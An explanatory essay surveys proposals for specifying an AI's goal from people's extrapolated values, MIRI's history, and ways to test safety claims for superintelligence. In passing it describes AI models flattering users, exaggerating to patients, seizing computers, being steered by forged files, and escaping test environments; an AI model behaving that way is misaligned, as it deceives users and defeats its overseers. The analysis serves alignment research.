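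Next, it works out the person's rational values by considering many ways the person could go on thinking and combining the values they would end up with. It gives more weight to paths that satisfy the person's own standards for making decisions, and less to paths that distort their values in unrelated ways. Finally, it combines everyone's rational values into one ranking of outcomes.

Ku's first step is a serious attempt at the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Charity alone wouldn't solve it, because Priya would count as perfectly rational if she valued buying lottery tickets on Fridays for its own sake. Ku's program could reject that interpretation if it found states in Priya's brain that represent money and guide her choices. But someone has to decide how to weigh charity against a close match with the brain, and a different balance could lead the program to attribute different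 values to Priya.

For someone like Nora, the program would give a single answer, whereas Yudkowsky would only record spread. Suppose, to simplify Ku's actual aggregation, that it took a weighted average of the two weights she might end up giving strangers, 0.8 and 0.2, and that the path to 0.8 satisfied her standards three times as well as the other. The result would be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Neither of the later Noras would agree with that figure. The definition gives a precise number even though the answer depends on which path she takes.

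Readers found problems in the last step. In a discussion under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, someone pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how the AI should handle risk. Ranking three futures as best, middling and worst doesn't establish whether the middling one is better than a coin flip between the other two. The compromise between people could also change if the program merged two outcomes that everyone agreed were really the same, because this would alter how far apart the other outcomes were ranked. Ku accepted the first point and planned to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

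Another reader preferred Christiano's construction because it takes fewer positions on what morality is. In a comment on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart*, that reader also doubted that people's basic standards determine their moral views. Environment and competition for status might matter more, and some people's situations may make them want to protect their present views from further reflection.

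Ku reported that about 42% of the program's procedures had an automated test, mostly the easier ones, since code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. One quantity it uses, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, is impossible to compute exactly, though Ku thought an approximation would do. While writing the code, Ku found that components that had looked straightforward often needed more philosophical work before they could be coded. A programmer can now dispute a particular line of Ku's theory, which nobody can do with the phrase "if we knew more". But without a brain model to put into it, nobody can use the program to show that its output would resemble anyone's values.

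### Asking a question that nobody asked

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) starts with an event that the builders can arrange. A program generates a large file of random text, the "question", and sends it to a person's computer. The person thinks for a day and sends back a file, the "answer". The AI does nothing until the answer arrives. Its goal then depends on what the person would have replied if the first file had contained a real question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

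A day is too short to settle what is good for humanity, but the person could reply with notes and ask for another imaginary day, in which those notes serve as the question. A chain of 18,250 such days would amount to fifty years of work. But each day starts with the same person on the same morning, who knows nothing of the earlier days except what the notes contain. They could build up a great deal of knowledge without growing older or living with what they had learned. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents*, an index of QACI posts, describes the scheme as an implementation of CEV, but the scheme is closer to a very long research project by one person.

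The arrangement avoids the circularity that troubled Yudkowsky, in which an AI changes the values it is trying to predict. The AI's questions are about a day before it began to act, so its later actions can't affect the answers.

The hard part is defining "what the person would have replied" without using words such as "person" or "computer", which the AI might misunderstand. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, who worked at the AI alignment organisation Orthogonal, set out a full mathematical definition in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

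1. Take a hypothesis α about how the universe began and how it develops, and give it a weight.
2. Search the universe that follows from α for three files. They are the question q, a file μ₁ that the builders save before it, and a file μ₂ that they save after it.
3. Replace q with a new question q′ and see how that world would develop.
4. Search its future for an answer.
5. Read the answer as a piece of mathematics. It must define a function u that gives every action available to the AI a score from 0 to 1.

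Let h stand for one complete hypothesis about the universe and where the files are in it, and let w(h) be its weight. Let p(u | h) be the share of weight that function u gets if h is true. In the simplest version, the score of an action a is then

Score(a) = Σ w(h) × Σ p(u | h) × u(a),

where the first sum covers every hypothesis and the second covers every function. The AI looks for an action with a high score.

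Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with invented numbers for illustration. The first has a weight of 0.03 and locates the question on the right computer, where the person's answer gives action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.2. The second has a weight of 0.01 and locates a forged copy of the file on an attacker's machine, where the attacker's answer gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. Action A then gets 0.027 and B gets 0.006 + 0.01 = 0.016, so the AI chooses A. If the forgery had a weight of 0.04, B would get 0.046 and win. The AI's choice therefore depends heavily on how the scheme weights the places where a file might be.

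To find a file, the definition considers pairs of programs. Program f takes a state of the world and separates the file from everything else. Program g takes everything else and a different file, and puts the two together into a changed world. Leaving out some details, a pair's weight is

simplicity × average of [shared past ÷ (running time of f + running time of g)],

where the average covers all the files that g could insert. "Shared past" measures how much history the changed world has in common with the original one. A pair that reads and rewrites a laptop's memory does well, because it is fairly simple and changes little else. A pair that claimed to find the question in the raindrops on a window would have to contain most of the question itself. In one definition of simplicity that Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit in a description divides its weight by four, so ten extra bits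 divide it by about a million. To resist forgery, the definition also picks the states closest in time to the event it started from.

An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, acknowledged that its method of separating a file from the rest of the world would return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope was that the cases that worked would outweigh the noise. The later definition's penalties for complexity and long running times give reason to expect this, but it includes no trial run, even in a toy universe.

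It also depends on components that nobody has. Every answer carries a signature, a string of bits computed from the answer and the question, so that the search can recognise the right one. Leake and Persson require a way of computing signatures that is feasible for the builders but not for the AI, whatever tricks a superintelligence might invent. They suggest that it could need a quantum computer while the AI has only ordinary ones. They also haven't settled how to combine the scores. They consider replacing the average with a form of bargaining that makes threats less effective, and mark both options with a symbol that means "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure".

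The largest missing component is the AI. In the mathematics it appears only as a program that takes a scoring function and returns an action. Computing the score exactly would mean simulating whole universes, so the AI has to guess. Leake defends this in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between characters from a Japanese cartoon. One of them says that, given mathematics that picked out a boy in the room, she could guess whether he was more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle without computing the history of the universe. A more intelligent machine, she argues, should guess better.

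Another character objects that she can do this because she is human like the boy. The reply is that the AI could ask people for help. That doesn't fit well with the rest of the plan. The builders seal the first AI in a box because its only goal is to get a high score, and it would otherwise seize the world's computers to work on the problem. They let it take a single action, probably one that builds a better AI, so it would have to make good guesses before it could ask anyone for help.

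The characters decline to discuss how to build such a machine. In Leake's view, anyone who published a method would get everyone killed soon afterwards, so the absence of a published method is little evidence that the problem is hard. But it isn't evidence that the problem is easy either. QACI defines one person's prolonged thought more exactly than Yudkowsky did, and someone could check parts of the mathematics now. It is much less specific about how to combine people's wishes, since it starts with one person or a small team in the hope that they will work that out.

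### Doing without extrapolation

In 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a simpler alternative to CEV called "coherent aggregated volition". It starts from people's current goals and beliefs and searches for a single set that does well on consistency, compactness, average similarity to what people in the population hold, and support from evidence.

This method would handle Fred and the diamond correctly. Fred's goal is to have the diamond, and his belief that it is in box A fits the evidence badly, so the search would keep the goal and replace the belief. The method would not help if Fred hated Steve and hoped to outgrow his hatred, unless that hope was already among his goals and somebody had decided how much it should count against the hatred. Goertzel avoided most of the difficulties about the order of arguments and the authority of an improved self because he did not try to predict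 what people would become. He still needed a measure of how similar two people's goals are and a weight for each of the four counts, but he specified neither.

An average of present values also preserves whatever most people are wrong about. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject averaging for a related reason. They argue that people's values improve as they face new situations and notice things they had missed, so averaging would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They wanted a method that lets better values prevail without anyone deciding in advance which values are better.

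Their method begins with an interview. A language model shows someone a difficult request that a user might send to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. The model asks what a good answer should take into account, and about choices the person has made in their own life. If the person offers a slogan, the model asks what they paid attention to when they had to choose.

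The model turns the replies into a "values card", which lists what the person looks for when choosing and considers important in itself. If you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you may look for one that is open and quiet enough for a personal conversation. Only the quietness would go on the card. Cards are more specific than single words such as "honesty", which can become one card about matching your claims to the evidence, another about phrasing things so that the listener doesn't misunderstand, and a third about speaking from the heart when it feels risky.

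Participants then compare pairs of cards. Card B is wiser than card A in some situation if a person who learned to choose by B would no longer need A there. B might capture what really mattered about A, or balance A against something else that matters. The comparisons form a "moral graph", in which each link records a situation, two cards, and which one a participant considered wiser.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. They found that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest. For the abortion request, these included values from women who had sought advice about having an abortion, although nobody had told the other participants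 to treat them as experts.

Those percentages measure whether people accept the process, which matters a great deal for a political arrangement, but they don't show that the winning values are wiser in any other sense. Ancient Greek participants might have ranked a card about a glorious death in battle above one about coming home alive, and most might have thought the result fair. Klingefjord and colleagues tested robustness only against well-meaning people who repeat political slogans, and left deliberate manipulation to later work. They did not train a model on the graph, so the trial doesn't show whether a model could follow it.

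Still, this is the nearest thing to an experiment on the clause about being "more the people we wished we were". Real people judged which changes in someone else's values would count as learning. In Yudkowsky's terms, they made a single step at a short distance, since everyone understood the cards they were judging. CEV would need thousands of such steps, and later ones might not seem like improvements to any present participant.

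### Keeping what can be checked

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan argue that developers shouldn't train AI on people's combined preferences. They want to align AI to people's aspirations without trying to calculate where those aspirations lead. They include the limits of CEV among the objections their position has to answer.

They distrust preferences because what people reward in the moment often differs from what they say they want. People want accurate answers, but when they rate a model's replies, they tend to favour the ones that agree with them. The result is a habit of flattering users, which researchers call sycophancy and have repeatedly found in experiments on language models. The public's factual beliefs are also wrong in predictable ways. For example, the typical person in a rich country underestimates how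 many of the world's children have been vaccinated. A model that learns from approval would learn to repeat such mistakes.

Kazeev and Phan therefore give the AI one objective, competence, and three constraints: factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values still determine how the AI presents its answers and makes the many trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree. Each requirement has a test that doesn't depend on whether anybody likes the result. A researcher can check accuracy by seeing whether claims a model rates as 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time. To check honesty, they can compare the confidence a model expresses with the probabilities it computes internally. To check competence, they can see whether a business plan worked or a patient got better.

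It matters that honesty is a constraint and not one more thing to maximise. Suppose 60% of patients keep taking a drug when the AI describes it accurately, and 75% do when it exaggerates the benefits. If the AI subtracted 10 points for lying, exaggeration would still win by 65 to 60. A constraint removes that option from the list, and the AI then looks for the most effective honest description. When nothing on the list satisfies every constraint, it refuses. (The figures here are invented, but Kazeev and Phan expect an AI that pursues good outcomes to discover lies like this one.)

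The constraints sometimes conflict. A law may require the AI to omit information, as European rules on delisting search results do. Kazeev and Phan would have the AI comply narrowly and disclose the omission where it can. If a government requires a model to assert something false and won't accept silence, they think the developer must either obey or leave that market. They also accept that an assistant too strict to write a sales pitch would lose its users, so in practice they would hold assistants to a higher standard than the surrounding society's, but not to perfection.

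Kazeev and Phan's proposal is much closer to something a developer could build than any of the formal proposals, but it answers a smaller question. An accurate, honest and lawful assistant can help a user who has a goal, but those properties don't settle whether a superintelligence should end animal farming. Kazeev and Phan treat such questions as part of the broad range of legitimate disagreement. Their claim that people would, on reflection, prefer an honest AI to a flattering one is a small extrapolation. It is plausible, but it rests on what people already say they want, not on an experiment in which they thought about it for longer. *Positive Alignment*, another paper from 2026, also does not assume that people's values converge on a single coherent endpoint.

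### Predicting what people would conclude

Jan Leike kept the prediction and proposed a way to get data for it. In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), written when he led alignment research at OpenAI, he suggested recording small, representative groups of people as they discuss questions about values with help from AI. Developers would train a language model to imitate these discussions. For each new question, the model would simulate many groups discussing it, and the AI would follow their conclusions. Leike presented this as a step towards CEV.

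Leike's proposal makes the clause about growing up "farther together" concrete, but it assumes that the discussions reach good conclusions and that a model trained on questions people have discussed will be accurate on ones they haven't. Leike gave a design but reported no experiment.

Researchers could test the model fairly simply by holding back some of the recorded groups, letting it predict their conclusions and comparing its predictions with what the groups actually concluded. Suppose that in 80 groups out of 100, the majority position is the same at the end as at the start. A program that always predicted "no change" would be right 80 times, so a model that was right 85 times would have learned only a little about how people change their minds. The useful figure is how often the model is right about the other 20 groups. Opinion polls taken before and after organised deliberation, such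 as those of Fishkin and his colleagues, already contain the kind of data this test needs.

Language models can predict people's present views reasonably well. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), recorded interviews of about two hours with 1,052 people and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted how each person would answer questions from a large American social survey. Its predictions matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, the model would typically get about 68% right.

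That is useful evidence for the first stage of CEV, in which the AI has to know what people think now. It doesn't show what their considered views would be, because the participants did not learn anything new or discuss the questions between the two surveys. People also disagreed with their own earlier answers after two weeks, which limits what any model could achieve. Some of those changes may have been second thoughts and others carelessness, and an extrapolation ought to treat the two differently.

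A better test would give people new information and time to think before checking the prediction. Nobody seems to have tested an extrapolation over decades, a combination of many people's extrapolated wishes, or a procedure that replaces itself with the one those people would prefer.

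## How close was the Singularity Institute to building a friendly AI?

In December 2008, Yudkowsky published the blog post *True Sources of Disagreement*, about his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI might overtake humanity. In the comments, one reader said that another, who used the name Tiiba, was overstating what Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute could do. "CEV is a sketch, not a theory", the reader wrote, adding that being concerned about friendliness was very different from knowing how to build a superintelligence and holding back for safety.

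In 2008 the Institute had no working AI, no design that anyone could have built and no finished theory of what would make an AI friendly, so the reader who corrected Tiiba was right. Tiiba's mistake was easy to make, because the Institute had announced that it meant to build a superintelligence, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was holding back or had nothing.

### What the Institute set out to do

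The Institute originally intended to build a friendly AI itself. Around 2001, its staff guessed on its website that their AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. They warned that this depended heavily on funding.

Outsiders could check that forecast against the Institute's technical documents. Hibbard read them in 2003 and complained that the safety guidelines did not rest on an adequate model of intelligence. For example, one guideline required the AI to model the process that had created it. Hibbard replied that any adequate account of intelligence would include modelling the world, so this should not need a separate safety rule. He thought the Institute had included the rule only because its account of intelligence was too thin. If he was right, the Institute was writing safety rules for a machine whose basic workings it had not described.

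The CEV essay improved on the guidelines in one respect. It no longer relied on undefined terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", as Hibbard acknowledged in 2005. This was progress in specifying the AI's goal, but the Institute still lacked the working theories of AI and of friendliness that its project would need. Yudkowsky had acknowledged this in his 2004 disclaimers.

### What it had in 2008

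*What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) lists Yudkowsky's positions without arguing for them. His plan was demanding, since he wanted an AI that could modify itself a billion times in a row and still be guaranteed to keep the same values.

To see what this requires, let p be the chance that any one modification corrupts the AI's values, and assume that the modifications are independent. The chance that the values survive all of them is

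(1 − p)^1,000,000,000.

If p is one in a million, the values almost certainly won't survive. If p is one in a billion, they have about a 37% chance of surviving. For a 99% chance, the builders would have to reduce p to about one in 100 billion. Nobody could establish such a low rate by testing, so Yudkowsky wanted techniques that would guarantee every change. He did not claim to have them. He described the careful researchers as people "trying to do the impossible", and thought that by default, researchers with shallower insights would build the first self-improving AI.

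Yudkowsky had a reason to think that a small organisation could succeed. In his view, intelligence depends mostly on good architecture, which depends mostly on deep insights. He also thought a well-designed AI could start learning from a small group of programmers. If that is correct, a few people with the right ideas might overtake much larger projects.

Hanson doubted this. He thought that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world, although together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million. He saw endless variations on a few old ideas in AI research instead of a rapid series of powerful new ones. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

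Even the higher figure is only about what some AI might do one day, so it gives no reason to think the Institute had the necessary insights. Hanson asked why Yudkowsky couldn't share his revolutionary clues if he had any, and what else could explain his confidence if he had none.

One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly complained that everything on his list of positions had been the party line in 2004 and that there had been no visible progress since. Someone asked whether visible progress had to mean running code, and pointed out that the blog where Yudkowsky was writing got over a quarter of a million page views a month. A large readership could help the Institute find researchers and donors, but it was not evidence that the Institute could build anything.

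The Institute might have been keeping its best work secret, but its silence was very weak evidence of this. If one group in 1,000 has a working design and hides it, and 95% of the other groups also have nothing to show, then learning that a particular group has shown nothing raises the chance that it has a design from 0.1% to about 0.105%. Another reader compared a secret theory of friendliness to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which is useless if nobody knows about it. The reader allowed an exception if Yudkowsky was supremely confident that he would program the AI first.

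How the staff spent their time was better evidence of how close the institute was. Yudkowsky managed one year of work on friendly AI with a colleague by neglecting everything else, and he also put a great deal of effort into a long series of essays on rationality. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the organisation, said in a conversation published by MIRI (2014) that for most of its history it had been busy with other things, such as strategy research, community building and rationality training. These may have been sensible ways to prepare, but a group close to a working superintelligence would probably have spent more of its time building it.

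### Critics who feared that it would work

Hanson also objected to the plan itself, arguing that an AI built to follow the considered wishes of all humanity would still be following a choice its makers had made for everyone else. He said many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war, even if its makers expected gratitude.

Yudkowsky thought this was unfair. He wanted everyone's considered wishes to count, and compared himself to someone who volunteers to split a pie into equal shares instead of seizing all of it. He said that by Hanson's reasoning, one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. This is a good reply to the charge that CEV is selfish, but it doesn't answer people who would resent having no say in the decision, however fair the result, and who would have only the builders' word that it was fair.

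A later discussion under the same list shows how little of this was a practical problem, since the participants were debating how to protect a program that nobody had written. One reader asked what the team would do if, during two years of secret development, an insider threatened to go public unless the others changed the CEV program. Some people suggested learning from Apple, or from how hedge funds protect their source code. Another doubted that the public would care, because most people would dismiss a programmer who claimed that some guys in a basement were building a superintelligent machine.

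### Requests for something to check

By 2010 the Institute's critics included people who worked on general AI. Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), accepted that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. But he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the Institute's stronger claim, that an advanced AI would probably be disastrous unless its design was provably friendly, so he had to construct one himself.

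The Institute's defenders often credited it with identifying the problem, whether or not it could solve it, and asked who else was even trying. Goertzel's complaint suggests that by 2010 the Institute had not explained the problem clearly enough to persuade a well-informed researcher, though his disagreement doesn't show that the Institute was wrong.

Goertzel's own history is a reason to be wary of builders' beliefs about their progress. During the dot-com boom he ran an AI company with more than 100 employees, and he thought it was close to success when the bubble burst. He was an experienced researcher and seems to have been sincere, but human-level AI still looked a long way off in 2012, so it is very unlikely that his company had been close to it in 2001.

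A large company such as Google might have been more likely to succeed than the Institute, even if it probably wouldn't try. If there was only a 10% chance that Google would start such a project, but its project would be 50 times as likely to succeed as the Institute's, Google was five times as likely to build the first superintelligence. These numbers are invented, but the Institute's supporters needed some reason to think that its insight would make up for such a difference in resources. They could also reply that Google's success was what worried them, because Google might build a superintelligence without making it friendly.

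*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) criticised how the Institute presented itself. In February 2014 its author added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute and that its criticisms no longer applied. Outsiders who had seen only a few of the Institute's statements could easily judge it too harshly or too generously.

In an interview published by GiveWell (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, discussed the Institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported its work. Tallinn said that tools for dealing with the problem would be more valuable than greater awareness of it. Karnofsky replied that the question was whether "this team, at this time" could build them.

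Tallinn answered that he would like to see them try. He compared humanity to a patient with a terminal disease, and thought that even if this wasn't the ideal time to build such tools, doing nothing would be much worse. That is a reasonable argument for funding an attempt with a low chance of success, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's question about how likely success was.

### Karnofsky's critique

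In May 2012, Karnofsky published a much longer assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining why he would not recommend donating to the Institute. As he understood the plan, the Institute wanted to develop a theory of friendliness before anyone built a strong general AI. It could then use the theory to build a friendly AI or share the theory with others.

Karnofsky thought that using the theory might be very dangerous. The builders would give an AI enormous power because they trusted the theory to make it friendly, and a single mistake in the theory could be fatal. He suggested that developers could build "tools" instead. Google Maps, for example, works out a good route and shows it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. A more intelligent program could recommend plans in the same way without carrying them out.

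Yudkowsky replied in June that Google Maps can choose a route because drivers mostly agree on what makes a route good. He said a program that planned for the whole world would need some way to decide which of its countless plans to show people, who could not check all the consequences themselves. He had a point, since choosing those plans would require much of the understanding of human wishes that a friendly AI needs. But people could still reject a plan that looked bad, so a tool would give them a chance to catch some mistakes.

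Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation address more directly how close it was to building a friendly AI. He thought it had achieved little relative to its ambitions and had passed up chances to test itself on smaller achievements that outsiders could recognise as impressive. This mattered more for the Institute than for most charities, because it planned to solve friendliness before anyone else built a general AI, and it believed its staff and supporters were unusually rational. If they were, they should have been able to do something difficult that other people could check.

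This test is imperfect, because a talented group might do badly at a commercial project if it cared about something else, and success with ordinary software wouldn't show that it could build a superintelligence. But repeated successes would have given donors some reason to trust the group's judgement, and someone with no technical knowledge could have asked for them in 2012. Muehlhauser, by then the executive director, agreed with some of Karnofsky's criticisms of how the Institute had operated.

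### The conversation of 2013

In 2013 Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to explain their strategy to him and two other sceptics, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Karnofsky admitted that the three often told each other MIRI had a bad strategy, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why.

Yudkowsky did not think the rest of civilisation was dealing with friendly AI, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Its strategy was to recruit people who could map all the theoretical problems along the way, and to raise the money to pay them. When Karnofsky asked for more detail, nine years after the CEV essay was published, Yudkowsky said his next job was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

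The research MIRI could cite was also far from a working AI. Paul Christiano was writing a journal article about a result from a November 2012 workshop. The result concerned how a mathematical system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. An AI that reasons about its own design might need something like this, but it would need many other things too.

Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should try to build its own friendly AI or produce research for others to use. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of finding an unknown project that was about to destroy the world and showing its builders how to make their AI safe. He thought builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start, though he said this didn't have to happen in MIRI's basement. Muehlhauser added that the quickest way to general AI was probably a huge, untidy combination of machine learning and narrower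 programs, and that someone who put safety first would build something very different.

If both men were right, MIRI's research would not help the projects most likely to finish first, because they would be building a different kind of machine from the one the research was meant for. MIRI was nowhere near building that machine itself.

Steinhardt was not convinced that builders had to include safety from the start. He thought the more technical work people did on safety, the later in the process they could add it. He also doubted that mathematicians were necessarily the right people for the job. Amodei asked about an image-recognition system that Google might build within ten or twenty years, using statistical methods that nobody fully understood. He didn't see why an AI would be dangerous just because it contained such a system.

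Yudkowsky mostly accepted this example. He was happy to use a well-understood learning algorithm to form beliefs about the world, as long as it did not make decisions. He was much more nervous about a part that could control how the AI changed itself, because a mistake there might permanently change the AI's purpose. The disagreement was therefore narrower than it had first seemed. It was mostly about the overall design, and whether anyone could assemble a powerful system from parts built for other purposes and then make it safe.

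They also discussed what evidence could justify switching on a superintelligence. If someone drew 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, and the contents never changed, Yudkowsky would trust the next draw to have less than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. But he thought a superintelligence acting in the real world would be a draw from a different barrel, because it would have abilities and options that it never had during testing. He therefore doubted that statistical tests could justify even 90% confidence that it would behave well.

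Muehlhauser compared building a friendly AI to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove things about others and add backup hardware. Steinhardt objected that Mars is a simple environment where little can go wrong unexpectedly. Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence would require much more work, and Yudkowsky thought the comparison made the problem look too easy.

An outsider listening to this conversation could easily have told that the Singularity Institute had a plan but not the ability to carry it out. Engineers about to launch a spacecraft can say which parts have passed which tests. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, by contrast, could explain what sort of tests and proofs they would want, but they had no system to apply them to.

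### From building to stopping

In 2014, MIRI published a research agenda that set out its open problems in mathematical terms. One was how an AI could trust a more intelligent successor when it can't predict exactly what the successor will do. Another was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or disprove.

MIRI's researchers used the history of chess to explain why they worked on such abstract questions. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation. The method was useless in practice, but it made the problem clear, and a computer beat the world champion in a match 47 years later. MIRI was trying to reach the stage that Shannon had reached in 1950. Even complete success would have left most of the engineering to do. MIRI would also have had to specify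 the AI's goal, a problem Shannon never faced because a chess program's goal is easy to write down.

From 2018 the organisation was harder to judge, because it began to keep most of its newer research private. Tiiba's guess that the group knew more than it was willing to say would have been more reasonable then than ten years earlier. But in December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that the private research its leaders had been most excited about, begun in 2017, had made limited progress, and that they were looking for more promising approaches. This is strong evidence, because a charity seeking donations for research has little to gain by saying that the research is going badly.

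In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders thought research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

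MIRI's leaders had more reason than anyone to believe that their work was close to succeeding, and they concluded that it wasn't. Their change of strategy doesn't show that a friendly AI is impossible or that other groups will also fail. They had spent years on one family of mathematical approaches, and they might be wrong about how little time is left.

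## How can a claim that a project is ready to build a safe superintelligence be tested?

In 2008, an outsider could see that the Singularity Institute was not about to build a superintelligence, because it had no AI system. The leading AI developers of 2026 are harder to judge. They have very capable systems, safety teams and published safety policies, and some of their leaders expect AI to start improving itself soon. But much of this doesn't show that they are ready to build a safe superintelligence.

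### Four claims that sound alike

A company that says it is serious about safe superintelligence may mean that it cares about safety, has a plan, can build the system, or can show that the system will be safe, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| We care about safety | The project gave up money, speed or a product for it | Mission statements and warnings |
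| We have a plan | Written steps, including what happens if one of them fails | A goal with a date |
| We can build the system | Working systems not far short of it, and forecasts that came true | Influence, readers or donors |
| We can show it will be safe | An argument that outsiders have tried to break, with tests the system could have failed | Good behaviour so far |

None of these claims implies any of the others. The Singularity Institute cared about safety but couldn't build a superintelligence. A company with enough computing power might build one without being able to show that it was safe.

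When a company's leaders warn that AI could kill everyone, the warning is some evidence that they are worried, but it is no evidence that the company knows how to prevent it. Listeners may easily assume that it does.

### What it takes to show that a system is safe

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power regularly have to make the fourth claim, and they do it with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the claim is specific to that context, a safety case for a chatbot that only answers questions doesn't cover the same model once it can spend money and run programs.

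*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well as release, since a dangerous model might do harm before it is released. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Opinions on this differ widely. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for a significant chance that anybody survives. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Transformer quotes, thinks companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to meet the standard people accept for nuclear reactors.

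Suppose a system has a 5% risk of catastrophe and its developer wants to reduce that risk a millionfold, to one in 20 million. To be 95% confident of a failure rate that low from testing alone, the developer would need about 60 million independent trials, representative of real use, without a failure. Nobody could run such a test on a superintelligence, so most of the case would have to rest on an argument about why the system behaves as it does.

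A developer can argue that a model won't escape from its test environment because it is incapable of escaping, because the environment is strong enough to hold it, or because it won't try. As models improve, the first argument fails soonest. The second lasts longer, but it is hard to see how anyone could rely on it for a machine that is better than every human at finding security flaws. A safety case for superintelligence would therefore depend mostly on the third argument, which developers find hardest to support.

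Some people doubt that engineering standards are useful here at all. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, by a physicist who worked at a firm that built submarine missile guidance systems, argues that it is a mistake for safety researchers to write such specifications for general AI now. The essay directs its criticism at OpenAI and the other groups racing to build the technology. If the specifications are premature, that is a reason to doubt that any project is ready, because a project can't show that its machine meets requirements it can't yet specify.

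### Five questions to ask

The following five questions draw on Yudkowsky's three problems, the literature on safety cases and the policies that AI developers have adopted. No published standard includes all five.

1. Is the target specified? Two teams with the same description should agree about what the AI ought to do in a new situation. Yudkowsky asked for this when he demanded a computable question in place of the word "right".
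2. Is there a method that puts the target into a system? This was the hard part of Friendly AI in 2004. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, still calls getting an AI to try to do the right thing the core problem of AI research.
3. Has the method worked where failure would have shown, and why should that carry over to a more capable system? A safety case needs tests that could have gone badly. The worry about carrying results over is Yudkowsky's, who compared a superintelligence to a draw from a different barrel.
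4. Who outside the project checked? METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the developers' policies include an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.
5. What result would stop the project, and has it ever applied such a rule? Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if they aren't. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that consumers couldn't easily get that help from it. People can agree to such a rule without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive.

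The first question can be harder than it looks, even for a limited machine. In the discussion of *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a 2017 document by Yudkowsky that MIRI published in 2022, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that extrapolated volition might be easier to specify than a simple task. To specify "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects", one has to define "undesirable side effects", which is hard, whereas "the utility function of this agent" may have a short mathematical definition. Yudkowsky replied that people don't have a known utility function, and that training examples from a weak AI can't show what people would want from options that only a strong AI could offer. His reply is a good reason to expect CEV to be harder to specify, but Kosoy's point still counts against the claim that a limited task needs no theory of what people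 want.

All five questions are about the machine and the evidence for it, but MIRI also had a standard for the organisation. In a 2017 strategy document, it described an "operationally adequate" project as one with trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, enough resources, good security, and the ability to keep its research from spreading. The project would also put a heavy emphasis on alignment and routinely look for ways its own design could fail. It would need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety, and developers who understood which part of their system was solving which problem. MIRI did not think any project met all the conditions.

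This standard reflects MIRI's view of where the danger lies, and some of it conflicts with outside checking. Keeping research secret makes it harder for careless groups to copy, but also harder for outsiders to find its mistakes. A project could let in a few trusted inspectors, though everyone else would then have to trust those inspectors.

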